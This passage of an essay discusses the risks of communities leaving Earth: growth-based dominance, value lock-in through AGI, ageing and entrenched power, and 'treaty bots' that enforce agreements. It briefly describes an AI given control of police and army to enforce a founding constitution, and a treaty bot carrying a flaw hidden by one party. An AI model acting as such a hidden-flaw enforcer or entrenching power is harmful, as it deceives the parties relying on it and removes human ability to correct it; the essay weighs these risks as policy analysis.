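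Even a modest departure could eventually threaten the people who stayed behind. If two communities start at the same size and one grows by 1% a year while the other grows by 2%, the second will be about 19,000 times as large as the first after 1,000 years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a group with access to resources in space, which might provide a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, could dominate everyone else without attacking them. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to outgrow rivals may be more likely than an immediate war, because the winner could easily coerce the others afterwards.

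The founders of a community that left to live by its own values might also deny that freedom to everyone born there. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. In the process Forethought describes, the founders might train an AI system to enforce their constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. As later versions learn and change, they would reload the original to check that its successors still have the same aims.

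Death has so far limited how long anyone can use power to advance their values. Forethought mentions this as one reason to worry about a world without ageing, in which the first people to gain power might keep it. The minority that wants to preserve natural death therefore has a better argument than the majority may have noticed, although term limits would address part of the problem with far less harm.

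Nobody could correct a distant community after it left, so the means of enforcing the conditions for leaving would have to go with it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement and that both parties could build together so that each can check how they work. They warn that a less skilled party might miss a flaw that the other had hidden. Treaty bots would also rely on much the same technology as a permanent constitution, so a mistake in the treaty could last just as long. The safest terms to enforce are therefore those that keep other choices open. Members could leave, hear from outsiders and change their own rules, and nobody could create minds that were incapable of wanting to do these things. A community that wanted a permanent law would find even these terms oppressive, but it could keep its law for as long as its members chose to.

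Until people have tested such safeguards for a long time, communities that want to leave should stay within reach, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. Forethought also favours delaying the widespread settlement of space and restricting how much anyone can claim there. For those who want to fill the universe with good lives, waiting loses very little, because by Ord's estimate the expansion of the universe puts only about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies beyond humanity's reach each year. The delay would be harder on people who intend to die of old age, since none of them would live long enough to reach another star. In the meantime, they could have a territory on Earth, which their children would be able to leave.
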